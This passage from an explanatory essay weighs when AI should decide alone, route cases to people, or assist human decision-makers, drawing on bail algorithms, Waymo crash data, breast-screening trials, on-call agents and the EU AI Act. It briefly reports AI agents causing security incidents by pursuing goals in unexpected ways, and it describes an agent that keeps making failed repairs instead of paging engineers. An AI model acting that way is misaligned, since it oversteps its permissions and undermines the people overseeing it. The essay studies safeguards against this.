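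On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The pattern was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crimes and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks make the study more relevant to high-stakes errors than most of the older comparisons.

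The successful judges had about as many years on the bench as the rest, and similar demographics and politics, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, but they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases afterwards.

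This is close to what Meehl feared, though the judges had little chance of finding a real broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. An adjuster who can call the worker and the surgeon has a better chance of finding one. In child welfare, there is some evidence that caseworkers' overrides make decisions more accurate.

If only total losses matter, the obvious policy is to stop most judges from overriding the algorithm and let the best ones continue. Angelova and colleagues could look for those judges because they had about 610 cases per judge and a clear outcome for everyone released. No insurer has that many spinal injury claims per adjuster, so insurers could not tell which adjusters to trust with those claims.

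### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the leading current example of AI that decides alone. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
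|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police reports and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, and Waymo's analysts weight them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, but they don't correct the other two rows for underreporting. Waymo's staff developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

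Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its advantage in the most serious outcomes remains uncertain. The 95% reduction is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. By the earlier RAND calculation, 271 million miles would be slightly too few to compare death rates even if nobody had died.

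An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, they did worse than human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but both results may be right, because Waymo's figures cover only injury crashes and run to 2026.

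The human rates in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, where California has barred the company's driverless cars. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard", the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department noted similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing hit. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars still run on ordinary streets.

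Even after the ban, a person who only wanted to minimise injuries would still choose Waymo over the average driver on the streets where the two were compared. But construction workers on a closed freeway are a rare and dangerous case, and 271 million miles of mostly uneventful driving were little help in predicting how the cars would behave around them.

### Losses nobody has measured, and faults that every copy shares

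Applying the rule requires an estimate of total losses, and the rare cases that dominate the total are the hardest to estimate. Losses from injury crashes can be estimated because there are many crashes and each can harm only the people in and around a few vehicles. Other kinds of loss have no such limit. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed losses, larger errors were enough rarer than smaller ones that the average eventually stabilized. If the number of errors above a threshold fell by half or less each time the threshold doubled, the average would be infinite unless losses were capped. The estimate would then depend mostly on the cap, which someone would have to guess.

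Supporters of this view reply that people's error rates are often unknown too. Few insurers know how often their adjusters mishandle spinal injuries, so keeping the adjusters also means accepting an unknown error rate. Delaying the use of AI can also do harm. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same miles its cars drove. This reply is fair where the two error rates are equally uncertain, but less convincing where people have decades of records and the AI has one good year.

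Shared faults are a separate difficulty. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a road layout that misleads one will probably mislead the next, and that may be why three of them entered the same closure. If *N* cases each have an error rate *p*, and the errors in any two cases have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance in the number of errors is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with a 1% error rate, nearly every year had close to 100 errors when errors were independent. A correlation of only 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, from about 10 to about 100, so years with 300 errors become quite possible.

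Each error can also do more harm when many happen at once. An insurer's appeals staff can correct 100 wrongful refusals of treatment spread over a year, but if 5,000 arrive in one week, many patients will wait months and some will get worse. The simple expected-loss formula, which multiplies the number of errors by a fixed loss per error, then underestimates the total.

People who hold this view can accept this point and add the extra harm from clusters to the sum. They can also reply that people share faults too. In the bail study, for instance, the weaker judges consistently gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. Unlike with judges, a company can correct a shared fault in every copy of an AI at once with a software update, or switch them all off, as Waymo did with freeway driving.

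The correction has to work, though. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, and the cars were driving into construction zones again by November. Someone also has to discover the fault before it does much damage. Cars among traffic cones are easy to spot, and the Waymo cars hit nobody. If a claims AI missed the same early sign of nerve damage in every back injury, the insurer might not find out until the lawsuits began.

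## The view that AI should handle typical cases and pass on the rest

A middle course is to divide the work case by case, so that AI handles the many routine cases and people spend their time on the cases that need it. At an insurer, for example, AI would settle claims for cut hands and sprained wrists, which would give adjusters more time for a spinal injury claim.

This approach is attractive because the same staff can spend about 17 times as long on each case if they handle 575 of 10,000 instead of all of them. But if the routing rule leaves a rare case with the AI, no person looks at it, whereas a tired adjuster would at least have opened the file when people handled every case.

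### When a handover is worth its cost

Most later work on routing starts from a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970. Chow studied when a machine that classifies inputs, such as printed characters, should reject an input and leave it to someone else.

Take a single case *x*. Let *A*(*x*) be the AI's expected loss on it, *P*(*x*) the person's, and *c* the cost of the person's time. The case costs *A*(*x*) if AI keeps it and *P*(*x*) + *c* if a person takes it. The total is the sum over all cases, so it is lowest when each case goes wherever it costs less:

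*hand over x if A(x) > P(x) + c*

In Chow's own, simpler version, every error counts as a loss of 1 and every rejection as a fixed loss *t* between 0 and 1. If the AI gives its best answer a probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so it should reject the case when *p* is below 1 − *t*.

The confidence AI needs to keep a case depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a person gets 3% of typical cases and 10% of rare ones wrong, and an error costs 100 on a typical case and 50,000 on a rare one. Suppose the person's time costs 20 per case. Handing over a typical case then costs 3 in expected errors plus 20 in time, so AI should keep it unless its own chance of error is above 23%. Handing over a rare case costs 5,000 plus 20, so the limit on AI's chance of error is about 10%. If people never made mistakes on rare cases, the limit would be 0.04%, and AI would have to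 be 99.96% sure before keeping one. On rare cases, the limit therefore depends far more on the person's error rate than on the cost of their time.

Usually nobody knows in advance which cases are rare. In the example, AI gets 0.5% of typical cases and 30% of rare ones wrong. Handing over a rare case saves 10,000 and handing over a typical one loses 2.50, and each handover also costs 20 in time. A handover is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the case is rare exceeds about 1 in 445. Since one case in 100 is rare, an AI with no further information should hand over everything. It should keep a case only if its details make it less than about a quarter as likely as usual to be rare. This policy is stricter than letting AI keep every case that doesn't look odd.

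### How many rare cases the rule has to catch

Suppose a routing rule sends people 80 of the 100 rare cases and 5% of the 9,900 typical ones, so they handle 80 + 495 = 575 cases. Their errors on the rare cases cause a loss of 400,000, and the AI's errors on the 20 rare cases it keeps cause a loss of 300,000. Typical cases add about 6,000, for a total of about 706,000. That is less than half the loss if AI handled every case (1,504,950), but well above the loss if people did (529,700).

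| Rare cases caught | Cases people handle | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 1,506,188 |
| 50 | 545 | 1,006,188 |
| 80 | 575 | 706,188 |
| 90 | 585 | 606,188 |
| 98 | 593 | 526,188 |
| 100 | 595 | 506,188 |

Each additional rare case caught saves 10,000. The rule has to catch at least 98 of the 100 rare cases for errors to cost less than they do when people work alone, and even perfect routing would reduce the cost of errors by less than 5%. The main saving is in people's time. If the rule catches 80 rare cases, routing is cheaper overall when a person's time costs more than about 19 per case.

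The extra time might also make people better at the cases they receive. If their error rate on the 80 rare cases fell from 10% to below about 5.6%, routing would be better than having people work alone, even if their labour cost nothing. But people might instead get worse after a handover because they have less practice, so the effect would have to be measured.

False alarms cost much less than missed rare cases. Suppose the organisation loosens the rule so that it sends 20% of typical cases to people and catches 95 rare ones. People now handle 2,075 cases, but the expected loss falls to about 560,000. The additional time costs 30,000, at 20 per case, while the additional catches save about 146,000. An organisation that tunes its rule mainly to limit handovers is likely to make it too strict.

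### Learning where the person does better

Chow's rule requires an estimate of how well a person would do on each case, which organisations seldom have. A simpler policy is to hand a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence falls below some level. In its design guidance, Microsoft advises developers to find the threshold at which failure becomes more likely or more serious, and to switch to a simpler system or a person at that point.

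A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether a person would do better than the AI. Suppose an AI is 60% sure of its answer on each of two insurance claims. The first depends on whether a warehouse worker's sore back comes from the job or from age, and adjusters get such questions right only 55% of the time. An adjuster could settle the second by calling the surgeon, and adjusters get such questions right 95% of the time. The threshold treats both claims the same, although only the second is worth an adjuster's time.

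*Learning to defer* trains the routing rule on this difference. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the name in 2018, in *Predict Responsibly*. Their training method scores the whole system by adding the AI's losses on the cases it keeps to the person's losses on the cases it passes on. Being poor at cases that people handle well therefore doesn't hurt the AI's score if it passes them on, and it learns to pass on cases where people have information that it lacks.

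Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For each example, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also that of "defer" if the person who handled the case got it right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule, which defers when the person is more likely than the AI to be right.

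Enough data on rare cases is hard to get. The method learns from records that contain both a person's decision and the correct answer. In the example, 10,000 such records would include 100 rare cases, and people would get about ten of those wrong. Ten errors are too few to show which kinds of rare case people handle badly. Developers also have to weight errors by how serious they are, or the training will concentrate on typical cases, where most of the errors are.

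### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, attach a guarantee to an AI's output. Usually, the AI gives a list of answers instead of one. The developers take *n* past cases that the AI did not train on and score how badly the correct answer to each fitted the AI's prediction, for example as one minus the probability the AI gave that answer. To get a 99% guarantee, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position 0.99 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as a cut-off. On a new case, the AI lists every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. An organisation can let the AI act when the list has exactly one answer and call a person otherwise.

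The list will contain the correct answer at least 99% of the time, however poor the AI's probabilities are. A poor model produces longer lists and more handovers. But the 99% is an average over all cases. Across 10,000 cases, 100 lists could omit the correct answer, and all 100 could belong to the rare cases.

A variant applies the guarantee to rare cases alone. Suppose an insurer has 49 old claims that turned out to be rare cases, and a model that gives every claim a suspicion score. The insurer finds the lowest score among the 49 and sends a person every new claim that scores at least as high. If the next rare claim is drawn from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 50, so the chance that it ranks last and is missed is 1 in 50. The rule therefore catches a new rare claim with a probability of at least 98%, which is also the break-even point in the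 example.

That probability is an average over the different sets of 49 claims the insurer might have had. With a single set, there is a one-in-20 chance that the true catch rate is 94% or lower. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the suspicion scores were useless, the insurer would have to send nearly every claim to an adjuster.

The proof assumes that old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Rare cases often break this assumption. A new industrial chemical may cause injuries unlike any of the 49, and a fraudster can study which claims go through and imitate them. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the method gives the insurer no warning.

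### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

The best field evidence on routing comes from breast screening. Radiologists find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women screened, and a missed cancer can be fatal. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which scans need a second reader.

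The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score and, on scans that scored 8 or more, the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

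Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692), and the false-positive rate was about the same.

An earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), broke down the first 39,996 scans in the AI group by risk score, which shows how well the routing worked.

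| AI risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The rule sent about 7% of scans to a second reader, and those scans contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. These figures are close to the 5% and 80% in the invented example. The 85% leaves out cancers that nobody found, so the true catch rate was lower.

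Those cancers are found later. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 and describes the result as fewer missed cancers. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

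Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Some of that gain may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. Lång and colleagues had raised this possibility after seeing a similar gap in the earlier data. But radiologists also found more invasive cancers with AI, 270 compared with 217.

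MASAI is good evidence that AI can direct experts' attention. It is weaker evidence for leaving cases to AI, because a radiologist read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back. The AI's marks and scores also helped radiologists as they read, so routing alone doesn't explain the additional cancers they found. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with mostly experienced radiologists.

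If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a workflow in which no radiologist reads the scans that AI rates as low-risk. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026), radiologists read about a third of the scans and the detection rate rose by 15%, but so did the share of women called back. The higher detection rate does not show how many cancers were in the scans that AI cleared.

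The threshold for passing scans on to radiologists determines how many cancers they never see. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated different thresholds on 2,652 scans, 653 of them with cancer. If radiologists skipped every scan with an AI score of 5 or less, they would read 47% fewer scans and never see 7% of the cancers. If they skipped only scores of 1 and 2, they would read 17% fewer scans and never see 1% of the cancers. AI has improved since then, but someone still has to choose the threshold for any such system.

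### Giving a chest X-ray to AI or to a radiologist

In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's opinion. An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that it is often better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease in past patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimate, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The benchmark was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

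The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' deviation from the benchmark by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. A radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow may count it twice after seeing that the AI gives a 40% chance of disease.

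They then looked for the routing rule that minimised the combined cost of wrong decisions and radiologists' time, as in the extended form of Chow's rule. They put a radiologist's reading at $10 and a false alarm at half the cost of a missed diagnosis, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, AI should decide almost every case, because a $10 reading would have to prevent the equivalent of at least a tenth of a missed diagnosis to pay for itself. When a missed diagnosis is very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

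These figures are for airspace opacity, a fairly common finding, and other conditions gave similar patterns. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and the rule considers one condition at a time. The gains from routing can also be small. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested a policy that chose between AI, a radiologist and a radiologist with AI on two chest conditions. When radiologists' time was free, the policy scored 0.025 higher than using the best of the three options for every case, where a perfect diagnosis scores 1. As their time became more expensive, the policy eventually gave every case to AI.

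Agarwal and colleagues' rule uses only the AI's own estimate, sending a case to a radiologist when that estimate is neither high nor low. This works on average because the AI's errors are concentrated among its uncertain estimates, but it misses disease that the AI confidently rules out.

### When AI is wrong and sure

The main objection to routing is that the cases that most need a handover are those where AI is confident but wrong. If a claims AI mistakes a spinal injury for a strain with 99% confidence, a rule based on confidence will leave the claim with the AI. A *silent failure* is a wrong AI output that shows no sign of doubt and so triggers no handover. In the 10,000-case example, AI keeps 20 rare cases and gets about six of them wrong. These silent failures account for 300,000 of the total loss of 706,000.

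Such failures seem especially likely on rare cases, because an AI's confidence usually comes from the same learned patterns as its answer. If an AI has never learned that numb feet can signal nerve damage, it will treat a claim that mentions them like any other claim for a sprained back, and with the same confidence.

Breast screening gives some indirect evidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top risk score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, it went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The upgrade therefore improved the AI on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not on those found only after a clear screening.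 Many interval cancers are not visible at the earlier screening, so a low score is not always an error, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested confidence-based routing. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online difficult questions on things such as science, long documents and whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. They adjusted the AI's stated confidence to match its past accuracy, chose the thresholds that worked best on 40% of the questions, and tested the resulting rules on the other 60%.

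AI alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best rule for routing questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over AI alone. A perfect rule would have gained 8.9 points, because people were right and AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. On the three sets of questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

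Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the AI was least confident, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But the gain was statistically significant only where the AI's main answer was right.

The study is limited because it used a small model (GPT-5-mini), its participants were not experts, and its sample was far too small to confirm a difference of 0.4 points. An adjuster with 20 years of experience would probably be right more often than these participants in cases the AI gets wrong. That would make more cases worth handing over, but it wouldn't make the AI's confidence a better way to find them.

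A model that can't answer a question may also guess instead of declining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that measures how often models do this on factual questions. If a routing rule relies on the model to flag questions it can't answer, a model that guesses on 60% of them would pass only 40% to a person, compared with 95% for a model that guesses on 5%. An organisation could therefore reduce silent failures by choosing a model that guesses less. But the guessing rate doesn't measure false alarms, where a model declines questions it could have answered. It also covers only factual recall, and a model that declines factual questions it can't answer may still misjudge a situation.

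### AI agents as first responders to software outages

Software companies are now having this argument about outages. Engineers take turns being "on call", so an automatic alert can wake them at night when something breaks. Most alerts are harmless. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) proposes that AI agents respond first, investigating every alert, fixing what they can, and paging a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled.

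Tane, who is building a product of this kind, points out that companies set their alert thresholds high because engineers' time is expensive. If the first look costs almost nothing, a company can run thousands of checks instead of fifty and notice small problems before they grow. For example, an agent that repairs a slow leak in the afternoon may prevent an outage that night. This is an advantage over the routing in the 10,000-case example, where the number of rare cases was fixed.

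To build trust, Tane suggests giving an agent the noisiest alert, the one that everybody dismisses without reading. For two weeks, the agent posts its analysis before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes something that the agent did not. But that alert consists almost entirely of typical cases, so even if the agent and the engineers agreed for two weeks, the team would learn almost nothing about how the agent behaves in an outage that happens once in three years.

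Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied a day later. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about the complex one they can't. Tane assumes the agent will recognise that it can't resolve the incident and page someone, while Hochstein thinks it may try to fix the problem and make it worse. People would then join late and face the original fault, the effects of several failed repairs, and perhaps an agent still making changes.

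This objection covers more than silent failure, because Chow's rule also assumes that a person receives the case as it first arrived. If the AI acts before handing over, *P*(*x*) rises with every failed attempt, and a handover that would have been worthwhile at the start may come too late to help. The same could happen on a claims desk if an AI refused a scan, then closed and reopened the file twice before an adjuster heard about the numb feet.

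Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, and he gives no example of an on-call agent that has done this. He draws on a talk by OpenAI staff about AI agents that caused security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face by pursuing their goals in ways no engineer had expected. He also draws on air crashes in which complex automation behaved in ways the pilots did not understand. These examples make the scenario plausible but don't show how common it would be.

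Anthropic already uses an agent as first responder when its internal system for testing and releasing code fails. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes are proposed code changes, which the engineer on call reviews before they take effect. Having a person approve the repair avoids much of the danger Hochstein describes, but it gives up part of what Tane promises because someone still has to be available. A separate agent at Anthropic acts on its own in one area, expanding or reversing the gradual release of new features, where mistakes are easy to undo.

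### Handovers that do not depend on the AI's confidence

One reply to the objection is to add *fixed triggers*, which force a handover regardless of the AI's judgment. Anthropic's example is a rule that pages an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release. An insurer could send every burn, spinal injury and amputation to an adjuster on the day the claim arrives. Triggers can also limit what an agent does. LeadDev describes rule-checking software that halts an agent's plan if the plan breaks a rule, such as never deleting a database. After one failed repair, a company that shares Hochstein's worry could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and page someone at once.

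It matters whether the AI or ordinary software applies the trigger for passing a case to a person. At Anthropic, Claude reads the paging criteria from a file and judges whether an alert meets them, so an error by Claude could still prevent someone from being paged. Software that compares two numbers does not have this weakness.

Fixed triggers catch only the cases somebody anticipated. They would work well for burns and electric shocks, which insurers recognise early, but badly for a back injury that becomes a mega claim over ten years. An insurer can partly make up for this by checking claims repeatedly, for instance when a worker is still off work after eight weeks or a new specialist sends a bill.

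*Independent novelty checks* look for cases that nobody listed in advance. A model separate from the one making the decisions measures how far each new case is from the training data and passes the most distant ones to a person. Xu and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, which they did not test. A detector would check the AI's internal activity for signs that it is confidently wrong.

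A novelty check helps only if it catches rare cases that the AI does not flag. Suppose the AI flags 60% of rare cases as uncertain and a novelty check flags 50%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which gives the 80% catch rate in the example. If the check catches only cases that the AI already flagged, the rate stays at 60%. Two models trained on the same claims are likely to miss many of the same cases. A novelty check would also flag the harmless claim from a worker who has moved abroad, and it could miss a spinal injury whose initial paperwork looks ordinary.

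A third safeguard is the *random audit*, in which people review a random sample of the cases that AI kept. Because the sample is random, people don't have to know in advance what a dangerous case looks like, so the audit can reveal kinds of failure that triggers and novelty checks miss. But it is a poor way to catch individual errors. In the example, AI keeps 9,425 cases, including the six silent failures. An audit of 5% of them, or about 470 cases, has a 26% chance of including at least one of the six. To have a 95% chance, people would have to review about 39%, which would use up much of the time that routing had saved.

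Audits are more useful for measuring how well the rule works. The same 470 cases would contain one rare case on average, so several rounds would give a rough idea of how many rare cases the rule lets through, long before lawsuits did. The insurer could sample more heavily where a mistake would be costly, such as among back injuries, and weight the results to correct for it. Audits also provide data for a system that is learning to defer. Once AI keeps most of the typical-looking claims, adjusters stop deciding them, and the system can no longer compare the AI's decisions with theirs. It can still make that comparison on the sampled claims if adjusters decide them without seeing the AI's answer.

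## The view that a person should make every consequential decision

Triggers, novelty checks and audits improve a routing rule, but AI still decides most cases alone, including some rare ones. People who find this unacceptable want a person to make every consequential decision, meaning any that could seriously affect someone's health, money, freedom or livelihood.

People who hold this view disagree about what the person should do. In the *approval* version, AI drafts the decision and a person signs it. In the *advice* version, a person works the case with AI's help. If a doctor requested a scan for a warehouse worker with back pain, an approval system would show the claims adjuster a finished refusal with buttons to accept or reject it. With an advice system, the adjuster would read the file and phone the worker while AI looked up similar claims.

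The difference matters most when the adjuster is tired or rushed. Under approval, an inattentive adjuster still issues the AI's decision. Advice requires the adjuster to make the decision, so inattention leads to a backlog that a manager can see. But advice saves much less time than approval.

### Reasons that depend on accuracy

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviews the case for human oversight of AI. Some of the arguments are predictions about accuracy, which evidence could refute. One is that a second look by a person catches errors. For example, when AI searches airline passenger records for possible criminals, it produces only probabilities, and police officers review the results before deciding whether to investigate a traveller.

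Another argument is that people know things the system doesn't. A teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong may learn that the student is caring for younger siblings, and can then extend a deadline. Corrêa and colleagues present this as an argument for empathy, but much of its force comes from the teacher learning a fact that the marking system lacked, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. The argument would be somewhat weaker if the system could ask the student too.

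Corrêa and colleagues also list three objections: overseers may rely on the AI too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. Experiments have tested how often reviewers catch errors. Even a good reviewer can add errors by overturning correct answers.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Other arguments would still apply if AI made fewer mistakes than any person. One is that somebody must be answerable for each decision. Corrêa and colleagues point out that AI has no legal personality, so a court can't hold it liable. Liability compensates victims and deters carelessness, but software can't pay damages or be deterred by the risk of having to pay them. A doctor who confirms an AI's diagnosis can be held responsible for it.

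However, a court can make a company pay for a decision that no employee saw. For example, a pedestrian injured by a driverless Waymo car can sue the company. Answerability therefore requires a responsible organisation, but it requires a person on every case only if people take more care when their own name is on the decision. That is plausible for a surgeon, but a reviewer who signs thousands of decisions a month may just take the blame for errors they had no real chance to notice.

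A second argument is that the organisation owes the affected person a reason and an appeal. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary", ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

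People can also appeal automatic decisions, so this argument doesn't strictly require a person to make the first decision. But few people appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of refusals of this kind. If patients with a good case appeal no more often than the rest, 95% of wrongful refusals go unchallenged, so getting the first decision right matters far more than allowing appeals.

Some decisions also need a person with the authority to make them. In many US states, a nurse at an insurer may approve a treatment, but only a doctor may refuse one. Schneier would keep value judgements for people, but even he can imagine machines applying rules that people have set and passing back the hard cases. His argument gives people authority over the rules, but not a say in every decision.

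### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

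- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. An overseer who watches automatic decisions on a screen and can halt the system might be enough, if that level of oversight suits the system's risks and autonomy. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

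The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly achieves what supporters of oversight hope for, in part because of how it divides duties between suppliers and users. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that it updates, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on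 quality management.

A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer who buys recruitment software in 2028 may therefore get a product whose designers did not consider Article 14.

American lawyers already have a more demanding duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. According to Aidid's *Toward an Ethical Human-Computer Division of Labor in Law Practice*, the judge found that one lawyer had broken Rule 11 because he read none of the cases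 he cited and did nothing else to check them.

This rule makes a named person responsible for a particular document, whatever tool produced it. It is workable because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists, much faster than writing the argument. But an adjuster may need as long to check whether a sore back involves nerve damage as to handle the claim from scratch. Aidid recommends that lawyers divide work with AI roughly as they would with a colleague, because any tool that attempts legal judgement will make some errors, and errors in court have serious consequences.

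### Why a tool built to automate makes a poor collaborator

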